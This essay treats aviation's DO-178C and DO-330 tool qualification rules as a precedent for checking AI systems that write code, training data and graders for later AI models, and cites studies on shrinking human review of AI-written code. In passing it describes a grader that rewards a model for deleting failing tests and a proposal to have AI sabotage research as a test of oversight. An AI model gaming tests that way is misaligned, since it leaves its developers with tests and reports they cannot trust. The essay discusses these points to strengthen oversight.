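# Software tool qualification under DO-178C and DO-330 as a precedent for AI systems that build AI

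## How aircraft software is approved, and why its tools matter

Civil aviation uses software tool qualification to decide how far engineers may rely on a program that writes or tests other programs. A tool needs qualification only if people don't check everything it produces. In that case, the company seeking approval for its aircraft must show the authorities that the tool can be relied on. The guidance is in DO-178C, which covers the software that flies, and DO-330, which covers the tools. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes both documents jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. RTCA sells them, so outsiders know many of the clauses only from regulators' circulars and engineers' explanations.

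AI developers have a version of the same problem, because their systems write code, prepare data and run tests for later systems. If nobody checks the code, developers have to decide what they need to know about the system that wrote it. Aviation has had a written answer to the equivalent question about its own tools since at least 1992, but that answer depends on the rest of the approval system and makes little sense without it.

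### How a possible failure sets the software level

Before an aircraft maker turns to software, its safety engineers work out what each system on the aircraft does and how it could fail, and they classify each failure. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses five classes in its circular on system safety, *AC 25.1309 1B*. A catastrophic failure usually costs lives and the aircraft. A hazardous one may seriously or fatally injure a few of the people on board, or leave the crew much less able to fly. A major failure cuts the safety margin or adds heavily to the crew's work. A minor one causes something like a routine change of flight plan, and the last class has no effect on safety. The ordering also appears in American law, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, which lists failure conditions by increasing severity, starting at major.

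Each program is assigned a software level based on the worst failure it could contribute to, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect. AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, a page from a company that sells tools to this industry, gives fly-by-wire as an example of Level A. In a fly-by-wire system, a computer sits between the pilot's controls and the surfaces that steer the aircraft.

DO-178C takes the level as given. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA that reconstructs the reasoning behind the standard, Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out that if safety engineers wrongly assign a Level A program to Level D, critical errors are more likely to be introduced and to remain, and nothing in DO-178C will correct the mistake.

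The level determines how many objectives a company must meet. An objective is one thing the standard requires the company to show, such as that the source code complies with its requirements. For some objectives, the company must also show independence, meaning that a person or tool other than the author did the verifying.

| Software level | Worst failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
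|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 or 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 or 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 or 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 or 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Two published counts of the objectives that require independence differ by three at every level. The higher count comes from *DO-178C Guidance*, a web page by the tool vendor Rapita Systems. It probably includes the objectives on dealing with the certification authority, since DO-178C has exactly three of these and they are the same from Level D to Level A. The difference matters little because both counts show 13 more requirements for independence at Level B than at Level C, as does Holloway and Graydon's objective-by-objective reconstruction.

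Going from Level D to Level C adds 36 objectives. At Level D the authorities look mainly at what the software should do and whether the finished program does it, while at Level C they also examine the detailed design and the source code. Going from Level C to Level A adds only nine objectives, but 25 more objectives must be checked independently, by someone other than the person who did the work.

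Rapita Systems also lists a failure rate for each level, at most one in a billion for Level A. Such rates are part of the analysis of the aircraft's systems. None of the objectives Holloway and Graydon set out requires a company to measure how often its software fails. The company shows that it built and checked the program with a certain rigour, and the authority accepts this in place of a measurement.

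### One requirement, followed from its wording to its test

Of the 71 objectives, 43 concern verification, according to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*. Verification covers the reviews, analyses and tests that show an output meets its objectives. Suppose, for example, that the designers of an aircraft want software to warn the crew when the aircraft flies too slowly.

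The software team first writes a high-level requirement. George Romanski, head of the certification company Verocel, told Wong in *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* that such requirements describe how the software should behave at its boundary with the rest of the system. Here the requirement might be to switch the warning on when the measured airspeed has stayed below the threshold for half a second. Reviewers check that the requirement complies with what the designers asked for, that it is accurate and consistent with the other requirements, and that it is linked in writing to the designers' requirement. From Level C upward, they also check that it can be verified, that it follows the company's own standards for requirements, and that any algorithm in it is accurate. From Level B upward, they also check that it is compatible with the computer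 that will run the software.

The low-level requirement comes next and is detailed enough to program from. It says that the software receives a reading every tenth of a second, adds one to a counter for each reading below the threshold, resets the counter to zero at any other reading, and turns the warning on when the counter reaches five. The count of five is a mistake, because five readings a tenth of a second apart span only four tenths of a second. The counter should go to six readings, which span half a second. At Level C and above, reviewers compare the low-level requirement with the high-level one. At Level B and above, someone other than the requirement's author must make the comparison, because the person who miscounted once may well miscount again.

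Suppose they miss it. A programmer writes source code that counts to five, and a reviewer compares it with the low-level requirement and finds no discrepancy. A compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor) then produces the executable code, which the team tests. The tests based on the low-level requirement pass, because they contain the same wrong number as the code. Engineers call this a common-cause error, in which one fault or shared blind spot affects both the writer and the checker. Other tests are based on the high-level requirement. One of these can reveal the error by feeding in a 0.45-second dip, timed to span five readings, which triggers a warning when there should be none. DO-178C calls for tests against both tiers of requirement at Level C and above, and this example shows one reason for doing both.

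The standard also calls for robustness tests, in which the software receives abnormal inputs such as an impossible airspeed. The team must then check that the test procedures are correct and measure which parts of the program the tests exercised. Level C requires statement coverage, meaning that every statement in the program ran in at least one test. If every test kept the airspeed below the threshold, the line that resets the counter would never run, and the measurement would reveal the gap. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires the tests to take both paths at each branching point. Level A has a further objective for machine code that can't be traced to any line of source code, which a compiler may have added.

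Suppose the programmer adds a rule to discard any reading outside the sensor's range. The rule doesn't come from a higher requirement, so it is a derived requirement, and the team must report it to the safety engineers. They may object that if the sensor broke, the rule would discard every reading and the crew would never get a warning.

That report back to the safety engineers allows a standard about correctness to support conclusions about safety. The checks above establish whether the software meets its requirements, not whether the aircraft is safe. Holloway and Graydon argue that this is enough only because a separate safety process supplies the requirements and reviews the derived ones. Software that meets its requirements is safe enough if they eventually include everything needed for safety, but a team that follows DO-178C will also implement bad requirements correctly. They add that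 the standard alone would poorly serve any community whose software developers habitually write their own requirements. Much of AI development fits that description, which seems to be a more basic problem for the comparison than anything about tools.

A second reason for some caution about the precedent is that, as Holloway and Graydon found, neither DO-178C nor its companion volume of explanations explains, for most groups of objectives, why meeting them should suffice. The committee that wrote the standard agreed on nearly all the objectives but on few of the reasons for them, and even less on the reasons for assigning them to particular levels. The objectives therefore rest on experienced people's agreement about what to do. That agreement is some support for the method in a field that has used it for decades, but it is weaker support for applying the method to a new kind of product, because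 nobody can look up what each objective was meant to prevent.

### What changes when a tool does the work

A tool could take over almost any of the steps in the example. A code generator could write the source code. *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013), an industry guide to the tool standard, mentions a program that turns test cases into test procedures and another that checks source code against the company's coding rules. The company saves effort only if it can then leave out the human work. To leave it out, the company needs certification credit, the regulator's acceptance that an activity, or a qualified tool, has satisfied an objective.

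Suppose a generator writes the code for the low-speed warning and the company drops the code review. Pothon describes DO-178C as relying on several verification filters in a row, and dropping the review removes one of them. The company still runs the tests, but an error that the reviewer would have caught is now more likely to reach the aircraft. The company has to replace the review with evidence about the generator.

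DO-178C, as quoted by Holloway and Graydon, requires qualification to show that a tool provides "confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes eliminated, reduced or automated". A company therefore doesn't have to prove that the tool is perfect. According to Pothon, the committee thought automated tools could be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis and wanted companies to use them, provided they were at least as dependable as the manual process. How much a company must show depends on the software level and on whether the tool could insert an error or only fail to detect one. The resulting tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

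This standard of comparison is awkward to apply to an AI system that writes code, because somebody has to know how good the replaced work was. Aviation largely avoids the problem by specifying the human work (its objectives, independence and records) in such detail that a tool can take over a defined piece of it. A software team that reviews its code informally has no such definition.

### Four editions and their legal force

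RTCA published the first DO-178 in 1982 and a revision, DO-178A, in 1985. The first edition classified software as critical, essential or non-essential, and the second used three numbered levels. DO-178B, published in December 1992, was a complete rewrite. It expanded the levels to the present five, based them on the worst effect that malfunctioning software could have on the aircraft, and summarised the objectives for each in tables. It also distinguished "development" tools, whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, from "verification" tools, which can at worst fail to detect an error.

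That edition lasted almost twenty years. In December 2004 RTCA and EUROCAE approved a joint committee to update it, and the committee met from March 2005 until November 2011. *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) records the view that *DO-178B* had struck a reasonable balance between effort and confidence, and the committee was told to improve it "without raising the bar". DO-178C and DO-330 are both dated 13 December 2011. The main changes for tools were that they got their own document, DO-330, with a full set of objectives, and that three criteria replaced the old pair of names.

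Neither document is law. In the United States, the FAA recognizes them through an advisory circular, AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The circular calls them "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software meets the airworthiness regulations, and describes itself as neither mandatory nor a regulation. But a company that uses the circular's method must follow it in all applicable respects and should satisfy every objective for its software level. The company keeps some choice over how it does so, because DO-178C separates objectives from the activities used to meet them and lets applicants propose other activities.

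The European Union's regulator, EASA, has a parallel text, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), which it harmonised with the American one as far as practicable. The European text is more explicit about what a company must do to use a different method. The method must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it for the particular product. The standard is therefore voluntary, but a company that departs from it still needs the regulator's approval and must argue that its own method is as good. Holloway and Graydon reported in 2018 that the FAA was working on an optional alternative of this kind, based on a small set of "overarching properties".

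### Using DO-330 outside aviation

The committee gave tools a separate document partly so that other industries could use it. A company that sells a testing tool to both aircraft and car makers would rather qualify it through one process than two. LDRA's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations*, another vendor's page, quotes the standard's list of other areas where it could apply, which includes the automotive and space industries, electronic hardware and aeronautical databases.

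Pothon explains that DO-330 applies only if a separate document governing the product says so. That document must also define the field's own criteria for when a tool needs qualification and specify which tool qualification level follows from them. For a given level, DO-330's objectives are the same in every field. The committee wrote the text for airborne software, which it expected to be the first and probably the main user, and added a section on how other fields might adapt it. An appendix gives an example of the criteria, copied from those for air traffic control software. LDRA notes that many other industries accept less exacting evidence for tools, often a certificate from an outside testing body, and expect something like DO-330 only for their most critical applications.

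An AI developer would therefore need a governing document before it could follow DO-330. That document would have to classify the harms an AI system might cause, as the safety assessment classifies aircraft failures, and derive the criteria and levels for tools from those classes.

### What an AI developer's tools produce

One difference between the output of these tools and aircraft software takes a few terms to explain. A language model, the kind of AI system that writes text and code, consists mainly of weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Nobody writes the weights by hand. A training program sets them by repeatedly giving the model examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the difference.

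Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of examples to copy. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader may be another AI model or a simple program that runs tests. Errors in either kind of grader affect what the model learns. If a grader gives full marks to a model that deleted the failing tests, training will make deleting tests more likely. A coding agent is an AI system, usually a language model connected to a computer's files and commands, that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input.

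Much of what a coding agent produces for the next AI system is ordinary software. The training program, the data selection scripts and many of the graders could have requirements, reviews and tests like those of the low-speed warning. The weights could not be handled in the same way, because no individual weight can be traced to a low-level requirement. If a coding agent writes a grader with a counting error like the one in the invented requirement, a reviewer can find the error in the code. But once the grader has been used in training, the error has also affected the weights, and correcting the grader does not undo that effect.

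## Deciding whether a tool must be qualified

Aircraft software teams use many tools that they never qualify. Under Section 12.2 of DO-178C, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires, and nobody verifies the tool's output.

The three verbs describe different ways a tool can save work. A code generator can eliminate the review of source code. A program that checks naming rules reduces that review, because the reviewer has one less thing to check. A coverage tool automates the work of recording which statements ran during the tests, which somebody would otherwise do by hand.

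*Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, explains case by case when a tool must be qualified. The group wrote it after drone developers complained that qualification limited the tools they could use, and the paper has no official standing. A company needn't qualify a tool that it doesn't use to meet an objective. It also needn't qualify a tool that could put an error into the software, as long as someone verifies the tool's output independently of the tool. This applies to requirements, source code, executable code, and data files that control how the program behaves.

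The condition is stricter for a tool that can't introduce an error but could miss one. Someone must verify the tool's output and also confirm the activity it took over. If a checker reports no faults, the report shows that the checker ran, but someone has to repeat the check by other means to find out whether it missed anything. An unqualified checker therefore saves very little of the required work.

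Engineers often simplify this decision. AFuzion, an aviation consultancy, lists three questions in its *DO-330 Introduction*: whether the tool could insert or miss an error, whether its output goes unverified, and whether the company uses it to meet or replace an objective. Since the answers about errors and objectives are almost always yes, AFuzion reduces the test to "Will the tool output be verified?" The same page mentions project teams that assumed they had nothing to qualify and then couldn't use a tool's output, with "disastrous" results. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* says a company should separately analyse each feature of the tool that it intends to use and judge how likely the rest of its process is to catch an error there.

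AFuzion's short version leaves out the list of required processes, which aviation can take for granted. An AI developer with no such list could apply section 12.2 word for word and conclude that none of its tools needs qualifying. The developer must first list what people would have to check without tools.

### A text editor, a compiler and a code generator

A programmer types the code for the low-speed warning into a text editor. The editor could damage the file, for instance if a search-and-replace command changed a number in a line the programmer wasn't looking at. But the company doesn't claim that the editor met any objective, and a reviewer reads the saved file, so the company has no reason to qualify the editor.

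Companies usually leave compilers unqualified, even though compilers seem much more dangerous because their output is the machine code that flies on the aircraft, and people rarely read machine code. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, this is because the team verifies the compiler's output when it tests the application. Suppose the source code correctly turns the warning on when the counter reaches six, but a faulty compiler produces machine code that waits for seven. A test that feeds in exactly six low readings will fail because the warning stays off. The test can expose the compiler's mistakes as well as the programmer's because it runs on the executable code, and its expected result comes from the requirement, which doesn't depend on the compiler.

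This argument has a gap, which the Level A objective on untraceable machine code is meant to close. A compiler might, for instance, add a check that an index lies inside a table, with a jump to an error routine if it doesn't. A team measuring coverage on the source code could find that every statement ran even though the jump never did. At Level A, the team must look for such additions and verify that they are correct. The company still doesn't have to qualify the compiler, but it does more verification where ordinary tests might not reach.

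Whether a code generator must be qualified depends on how a company uses it. A company that uses a generator to turn diagrams into source code needn't qualify it if the company reviews the code against the diagrams. If the company skips that review on Level A software, it must qualify the generator to the strictest level, a case that the Forum gives as its example.

Both companies test the executable code, but only the generator must be qualified, because the company using it has stopped reviewing the source code. From Level C upward, DO-178C has separate objectives for source code, such as compliance with the low-level requirements, and passing tests doesn't satisfy them. The company that uses a compiler still does all of its required checks. A coding agent is in the same position as the generator if its developer stops reading the source code it writes because the tests pass.

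### Five tools at an imaginary AI developer

To apply the test to AI, suppose a developer is training a model to repair faulty programs. The model learns from practice problems, and the developer keeps a separate set of exam problems to measure the finished model. A model that has practised on the exam problems will score too high, so one of the developer's requirements is that no exam problem may appear among the practice problems, even reworded. The developer has also drawn up its own list of required checks, modelled on DO-178C's objectives, and uses five AI tools.

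| Tool | Output | What someone would verify it against |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that writes training code | A script that removes exam problems from the practice set | The written requirement |
| Agent that writes tests | Tests of that script | The written requirement, not the script |
| Model that reviews changes | Comments or an approval | The change itself, read afresh |
| Model that generates training data | New practice problems with solutions | A specification of what a good problem contains |
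| Grader | A score for every attempt during training | Whether the attempt repaired the program |

The coding agent writes a script that deletes any practice problem whose text exactly matches an exam problem but leaves reworded copies in. A reviewer can spot this quickly by comparing the script with the requirement, but probably can't spot it from the agent's own summary, "removes exam problems from the practice set", because that fits the faulty script as well as a correct one. In practice, the requirement might exist only as a sentence that an engineer once typed to the agent, and then the reviewer has nothing to compare the script with.

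The testing agent reads the script and writes tests that confirm it removes exact copies, and all of them pass. This is the same common-cause error as in the low-speed warning example. DO-178C requires someone to check the test procedures, and that person would ask whether any test includes a reworded problem. Without that check, the tests are themselves unverified output, and the developer can't use them to justify leaving the agent that wrote the script unqualified.

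Next, the reviewing model approves the change. A person can verify that approval only by reviewing the change again. If an engineer reviews every change anyway, the model needs no qualification, but it does need qualification once its approval replaces the engineer's.

The data model produces, say, 100,000 practice problems. The developer can run every solution to see whether it works, but that doesn't show whether the problem makes sense or resembles an exam problem. So an engineer reads 300 problems chosen at random and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of all the problems were faulty, a sample of 300 would contain no faulty ones only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The engineer can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1,000 problems are faulty, if she would recognise a faulty one. But she hasn't verified the other 99,700. Her sample is evidence of how reliable the data model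 is, and a company gathers that kind of evidence to qualify a tool, not to exempt it from qualification.

The grader may give millions of scores, far more than people can check one by one. If it is an ordinary program, reviewing its source code is well worth doing, but that does not verify its output. It is hard to see how a developer could exempt a grader under section 12.2 at any realistic scale.

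In this example, the developer cannot skip qualifying the upstream tools on the grounds that it tests the finished model, even though testing the executable excuses the compiler. The faulty script let exam problems into the practice set, so the finished model does better than it should on the exam that the developer relies on to find faults. More generally, aircraft software has written requirements for what the executable must do, with tests for each of them, while an exam covers only some of what a model can do.

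### How much of this work AI does

AI systems already do a large share of the work in the example, if the companies' own figures are right. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase as of May 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper also cites an interview in which OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave 80% for his company. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers in spring 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, as reported in Inshorts' *75% of Google's new code is AI-generated*.

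Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing the training, and research. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its overall research and development work as of August 2026. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. Bodkin and colleagues relay the definition of leading as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises, corrects and approves. They point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve the work without understanding the result.

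The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* relays a newer Google claim that teams using the company's Gemini 4 Argon model shipped 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. The article doesn't explain how the teams counted errors. If they counted only the errors that people noticed, reading less of the code would also lower the count.

None of these figures shows how much of the code anyone verified, though Google's statements come closest. In October 2024, when AI generated a little over a quarter of the company's new code, Pichai said engineers "reviewed and accepted" it, according to Futurism's *This helps our engineers do more and move faster*. By 2026 the phrase was "approved by engineers". The change may mean nothing, and neither phrase makes clear what an engineer has to do before approving the code.

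Accounts from inside the companies differ on whether people still read the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint on Anthropic's output, which suggests that people there were still reviewing code. But Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher thought that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Bodkin and colleagues collected these remarks to argue for a new kind of audit, and a few remarks can't show how a whole company works.

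### Whether people still review the code

The most detailed evidence on review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company that is not an AI developer. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, which colleagues can review before it is merged. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

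The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To see how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use the tools with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same over those months. Their cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

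By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Total volume had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
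| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. The volume of changes also tripled, so there were roughly nine times as many unreviewed changes, if both comparisons start from the same months.

Yet the usual signs of trouble didn't appear. The merge rate, the share of proposed changes that the company accepted, stayed about flat. The revert rate, the share of changes that undo an earlier one, was also about flat and if anything fell slightly. People who submitted an AI-written change were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after it was merged.

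This could mean that review still worked. People at this firm may have skipped the changes that needed no reading and concentrated on the rest. Some of the details support this view. After the announcement, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, once He and colleagues allowed for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, and were no less likely to get a human review. Reviewers who gave these changes only a cursory look would probably not have taken longer over them.

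The same figures also fit a review process that had become a formality. The merge rate measures how many changes pass review, so it stays high if reviewers become more lenient. Teams revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and people who read less code may notice fewer problems. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and harm to maintainability. They find no sign of a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out a slower one. They treat their estimates as an upper bound because they consider the firm close to a best case for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects.

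The evidence from open-source projects is also mixed. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor nearly tripled. Throughout that period, about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use had a human reviewer. The rate for changes with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Human comments per line of code fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. Reviewers may therefore have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. Similarly, the typical reviewer in the study by He and colleagues wrote about three commented reviews a month both before and after.

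Other settings have much less review. In Bodkin and colleagues' full sample, fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts that used automation to submit 300 or more in a quarter had a human reviewer. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, 79% of the merged changes that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers who owned little of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Because review rates differ so much between settings, an outsider can learn very little from the claim "our engineers review the code" until someone measures how often they do.

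All three studies measured reviewing activity, but none measured how many of the defects in AI-written code the reviewers found, which is the most important thing to know before relying on review. Older research suggests that review matters. Bodkin and colleagues cite McIntosh and others (2014), who found that participation in reviews predicted software quality, measured by defects found after release. But people had written that software slowly enough for other people to read it. Bodkin and colleagues also describe experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which using AI to learn a new programming library left developers worse at reading and debugging code. If the same is true of working engineers, the people approving AI-written changes may be losing some of the skill they need to review them.

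Under aviation's test, a company that wants to leave a tool unqualified has to show that verification took place, so nobody else has to settle which reading of the firm's figures is right. At He and colleagues' firm, 32% of changes had no human reviewer. For those changes, the coding tools' output was unverified unless the AI reviewers counted, and they could count only if someone had qualified them. Another half of the changes had an approval but no comment. Some of those reviewers surely read the code carefully, but an authority can't tell which ones did from the approval alone.

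### When review is enough to exempt a tool

No standard specifies how good a review of AI-written code must be, but a workable rule can combine DO-178C's objectives with one added measurement. Under this rule, a developer may leave an AI tool unqualified for a given use if two conditions are met. First, for each output, someone other than the person who directed the tool has compared all of it with a written requirement and recorded the result. Second, tests with planted errors show that these reviewers find errors in the tool's output at least as often as in code written by people.

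The reviewer should be someone other than the engineer who gave the agent its instructions, because that engineer may share the agent's misunderstanding. In the invented example, an engineer who forgot to mention reworded problems would probably also overlook them when reading the script. As in DO-178C, a developer could reasonably relax this independence requirement where an error would do little harm.

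The requirement has to be written before the review, and the agent mustn't be its only author. Otherwise the reviewer compares the agent's code with the agent's own account of it. The record of the review matters because a company should be able to give the FAA, on request, any data needed to show that it met its objectives. An approval without comment wouldn't be enough, but a line such as "checked against requirement 12; reworded problems not handled; returned" would be.

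The developer can get the number missing from the studies by planting known errors in some changes, without telling the reviewers which ones, and counting how many they catch. The developer removes the errors before anything goes into use. If reviewers find all 30 of 30 planted errors, the developer can be 95% confident that they find at least about 90% of errors of that kind, since reviewers with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect result. Finding 20 out of 20 supports only about 86%. The developer needs the same count for human-written code as a comparison. The results may overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch, because planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents really make, and reviewers who know about the exercise may read more carefully than usual.

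Bodkin and colleagues discuss two proposals that come close to this measurement. Chan and others (2026) suggest directing an AI system to sabotage research and seeing whether the existing oversight catches it. Bodkin and colleagues themselves want outside auditors to question the people responsible for a piece of work, who would have to explain it without AI help and stop development if they couldn't. Their arithmetic resembles the calculation for planted errors. If a quarter of all contributions would fail such an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Nobody has yet tried these audits at an AI developer. They would show whether the people who approved the work understood it, but an engineer can understand a script well and still miss a fault in it.

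Reviewing to this standard takes time that AI developers may not have. At He and colleagues' firm, the load on each reviewer had already doubled, and half of all changes were approved without comment. A developer that followed the rule everywhere would lose much of the speed it had gained. But it can apply the rule selectively, because the exemption covers a particular use of a tool. The script that keeps exam problems out of the practice set is short enough for an engineer to check all of it against the requirement, and its errors are serious enough to justify the time. The developer can therefore leave the agent unqualified for that job. Where the same agent writes thousands of lines a day that nobody reads, the developer has to qualify it or have a qualified tool check its output.

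## Setting how strictly a tool must be qualified

Once a company knows that a tool needs qualifying, it finds the tool qualification level in a table. One side of the table is the software level, from A to D. The other side is one of three criteria, which Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, summarises from DO-178C:

- **Criterion 1** covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that the tool could insert an error.
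- **Criterion 2** covers a tool that automates verification and could miss an error, if the company also uses its results to justify cutting other verification, or cutting development work that could affect the software.
- **Criterion 3** covers any other tool that could miss an error in its intended use.

Rapita Systems gives the whole table:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
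| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The cost of qualifying a tool varies widely by level. A tool at TQL-1 has to meet 76 objectives and a tool at TQL-5 only 14, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. At TQL-5, the company needs no records of the tool's development. Most tools are at TQL-5.

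On Level A software, a code generator whose output nobody reviews needs the strictest qualification, while a tool that checks the same code against the company's coding rules needs the lightest. This is probably because a generator can introduce a mistake, whereas a checker can only miss one that somebody has already made. Even a generator's faults are often harmless. Pothon notes that it may crash and produce nothing, write code that the compiler rejects, or get a comment wrong. A fault is dangerous when the resulting code does the wrong thing and gets past every later check.

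### Why some checkers need a stricter level

DO-178B put all verification tools in one class. The committee split that class because companies can use the same checker to justify very different reductions in work. An appendix to DO-330 illustrates the split with a proof tool and a static analyser. A proof tool shows mathematically that code has a stated property for every possible input. A static analyser examines code without running it, usually for particular kinds of error such as division by zero. RTCA charges for DO-330, but Pothon reports the appendix's main point, that criteria 2 and 3 differ only in the certification credit the company claims, so either tool can fall under either criterion.

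Suppose a proof tool shows that the source code for the low-speed warning turns it on at the sixth low reading, as the corrected low-level requirement specifies. If the company uses the proof only to replace a manual review of the code against that requirement, criterion 3 applies. If it also drops the tests based on the requirement, criterion 2 applies. Those tests ran the machine code, and the proof covers only the source code, so dropping them removes one chance to catch a compiler fault.

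A static analyser usually supports a narrower claim. Suppose it shows that the counter of low readings can never grow too large for the memory set aside for it. Using that result to replace the reviewer's own check for overflow falls under criterion 3. But a programmer might also rely on the result to leave out the line that caps the counter at a safe maximum, which brings the analyser under criterion 2 because it saves development work. If the analyser is wrong, the aircraft then carries a program with less protection against overflow.

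Pothon's 2013 guide explains the stricter level by the several verification filters that DO-178C requires. A company that relies on criterion 2 removes a filter on the grounds that the tool is thorough enough to make it useless. (The guide has "criteria 3" in this passage, but the argument makes sense only for criterion 2.)

The change affects only Levels A and B, where it raises a checker from TQL-5 to TQL-4. At TQL-4 the company needs a description of everything the tool does, some detail of its architecture, and evidence that the tool matches the description. A company that bought the tool may be unable to get these from the vendor. It can then stay at TQL-5 by claiming less credit for the tool, but it must do more of the other work that the tool would have replaced. A company that had qualified a verification tool under DO-178B could often keep using its old process, but the FAA says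 it should requalify the tool if the new rules call for TQL-4.

Pothon also describes a way to qualify a tool more strictly in stages. The company first qualifies the tool at TQL-5 and keeps doing its other checks. If its records show over time that some of those checks never find anything, it can propose dropping them and use the records as part of the case for TQL-4. This is a sensible route for an AI developer too, but a review may find nothing either because there are no errors or because nobody is reading carefully. Planting errors would help the developer distinguish between the two.

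### Whether training data and grades are part of the product

Criterion 1 depends on whether a tool's output becomes part of the product, which is harder to judge for a model than for an aircraft program. A finished model contains weights, but not the practice problems it learned from or the scores it received.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software counts source code among the outputs of criterion 1 tools, although the aircraft carries machine code instead. So even in aviation, an output's absence from the finished product doesn't settle how strictly the tool must be qualified. The Forum also counts the data files that control a program, and weights look very much like these. Training data is one step further back, since the training program calculates the weights from it.

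*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020), a paper on certifying aircraft systems, supports counting the data. Data may influence what a conventional program does, but in machine learning they describe the logic, as code does in a conventional program. The paper compares this role, "to some extent", to that of binary code.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) instead places training upstream, in system design, so that only the trained model enters the software life cycle. The training data would then resemble the measurements engineers use to decide what a program should do. The paper argues that a machine-learning system can meet the Level D objectives this way. The argument is easiest to make at Level D because that level's objectives don't cover the detailed design or source code. Another argument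 for leaving the data out of the software life cycle is that one bad example among 100,000 may not noticeably affect the model.

The case for counting the data is stronger, at least for models whose failures could be serious. Criterion 1 covers tools that could insert an error, even if some faults have no effect. And the case for ignoring the data relies on tests of the finished model, which would be unreliable if exam problems had leaked.

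A grader used in training fits criterion 1, even though it judges attempts as a checker would, because its grades affect the model's weights. A grader that rewards deleting failing tests, for example, puts an error into the product. If the developer uses the same grader only to evaluate the finished model, a wrong grade doesn't change the weights, so the grader is acting as a checker, which suggests criterion 3.

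### The five tools classified

The table below applies these decisions to the imaginary developer's five tools, assuming that nobody verifies their output and, for now, that the code-repair model counts as Level A.

| Tool | How the developer uses it | Criterion | TQL at Level A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that writes training code | Its script decides which problems the model learns from | 1 | TQL-1 |
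| Agent that writes tests | It replaces the person who wrote the tests | 3 | TQL-5 |
| | Its passing tests also justify dropping human review of the script | 2 | TQL-4 |
| Model that reviews changes | Its approval replaces a human review | 3 | TQL-5 |
| | Its approval also justifies running fewer tests | 2 | TQL-4 |
| Model that generates training data | The code-repair model learns from its problems | 1 | TQL-1 |
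| Grader | Its scores adjust the weights | 1 | TQL-1 |
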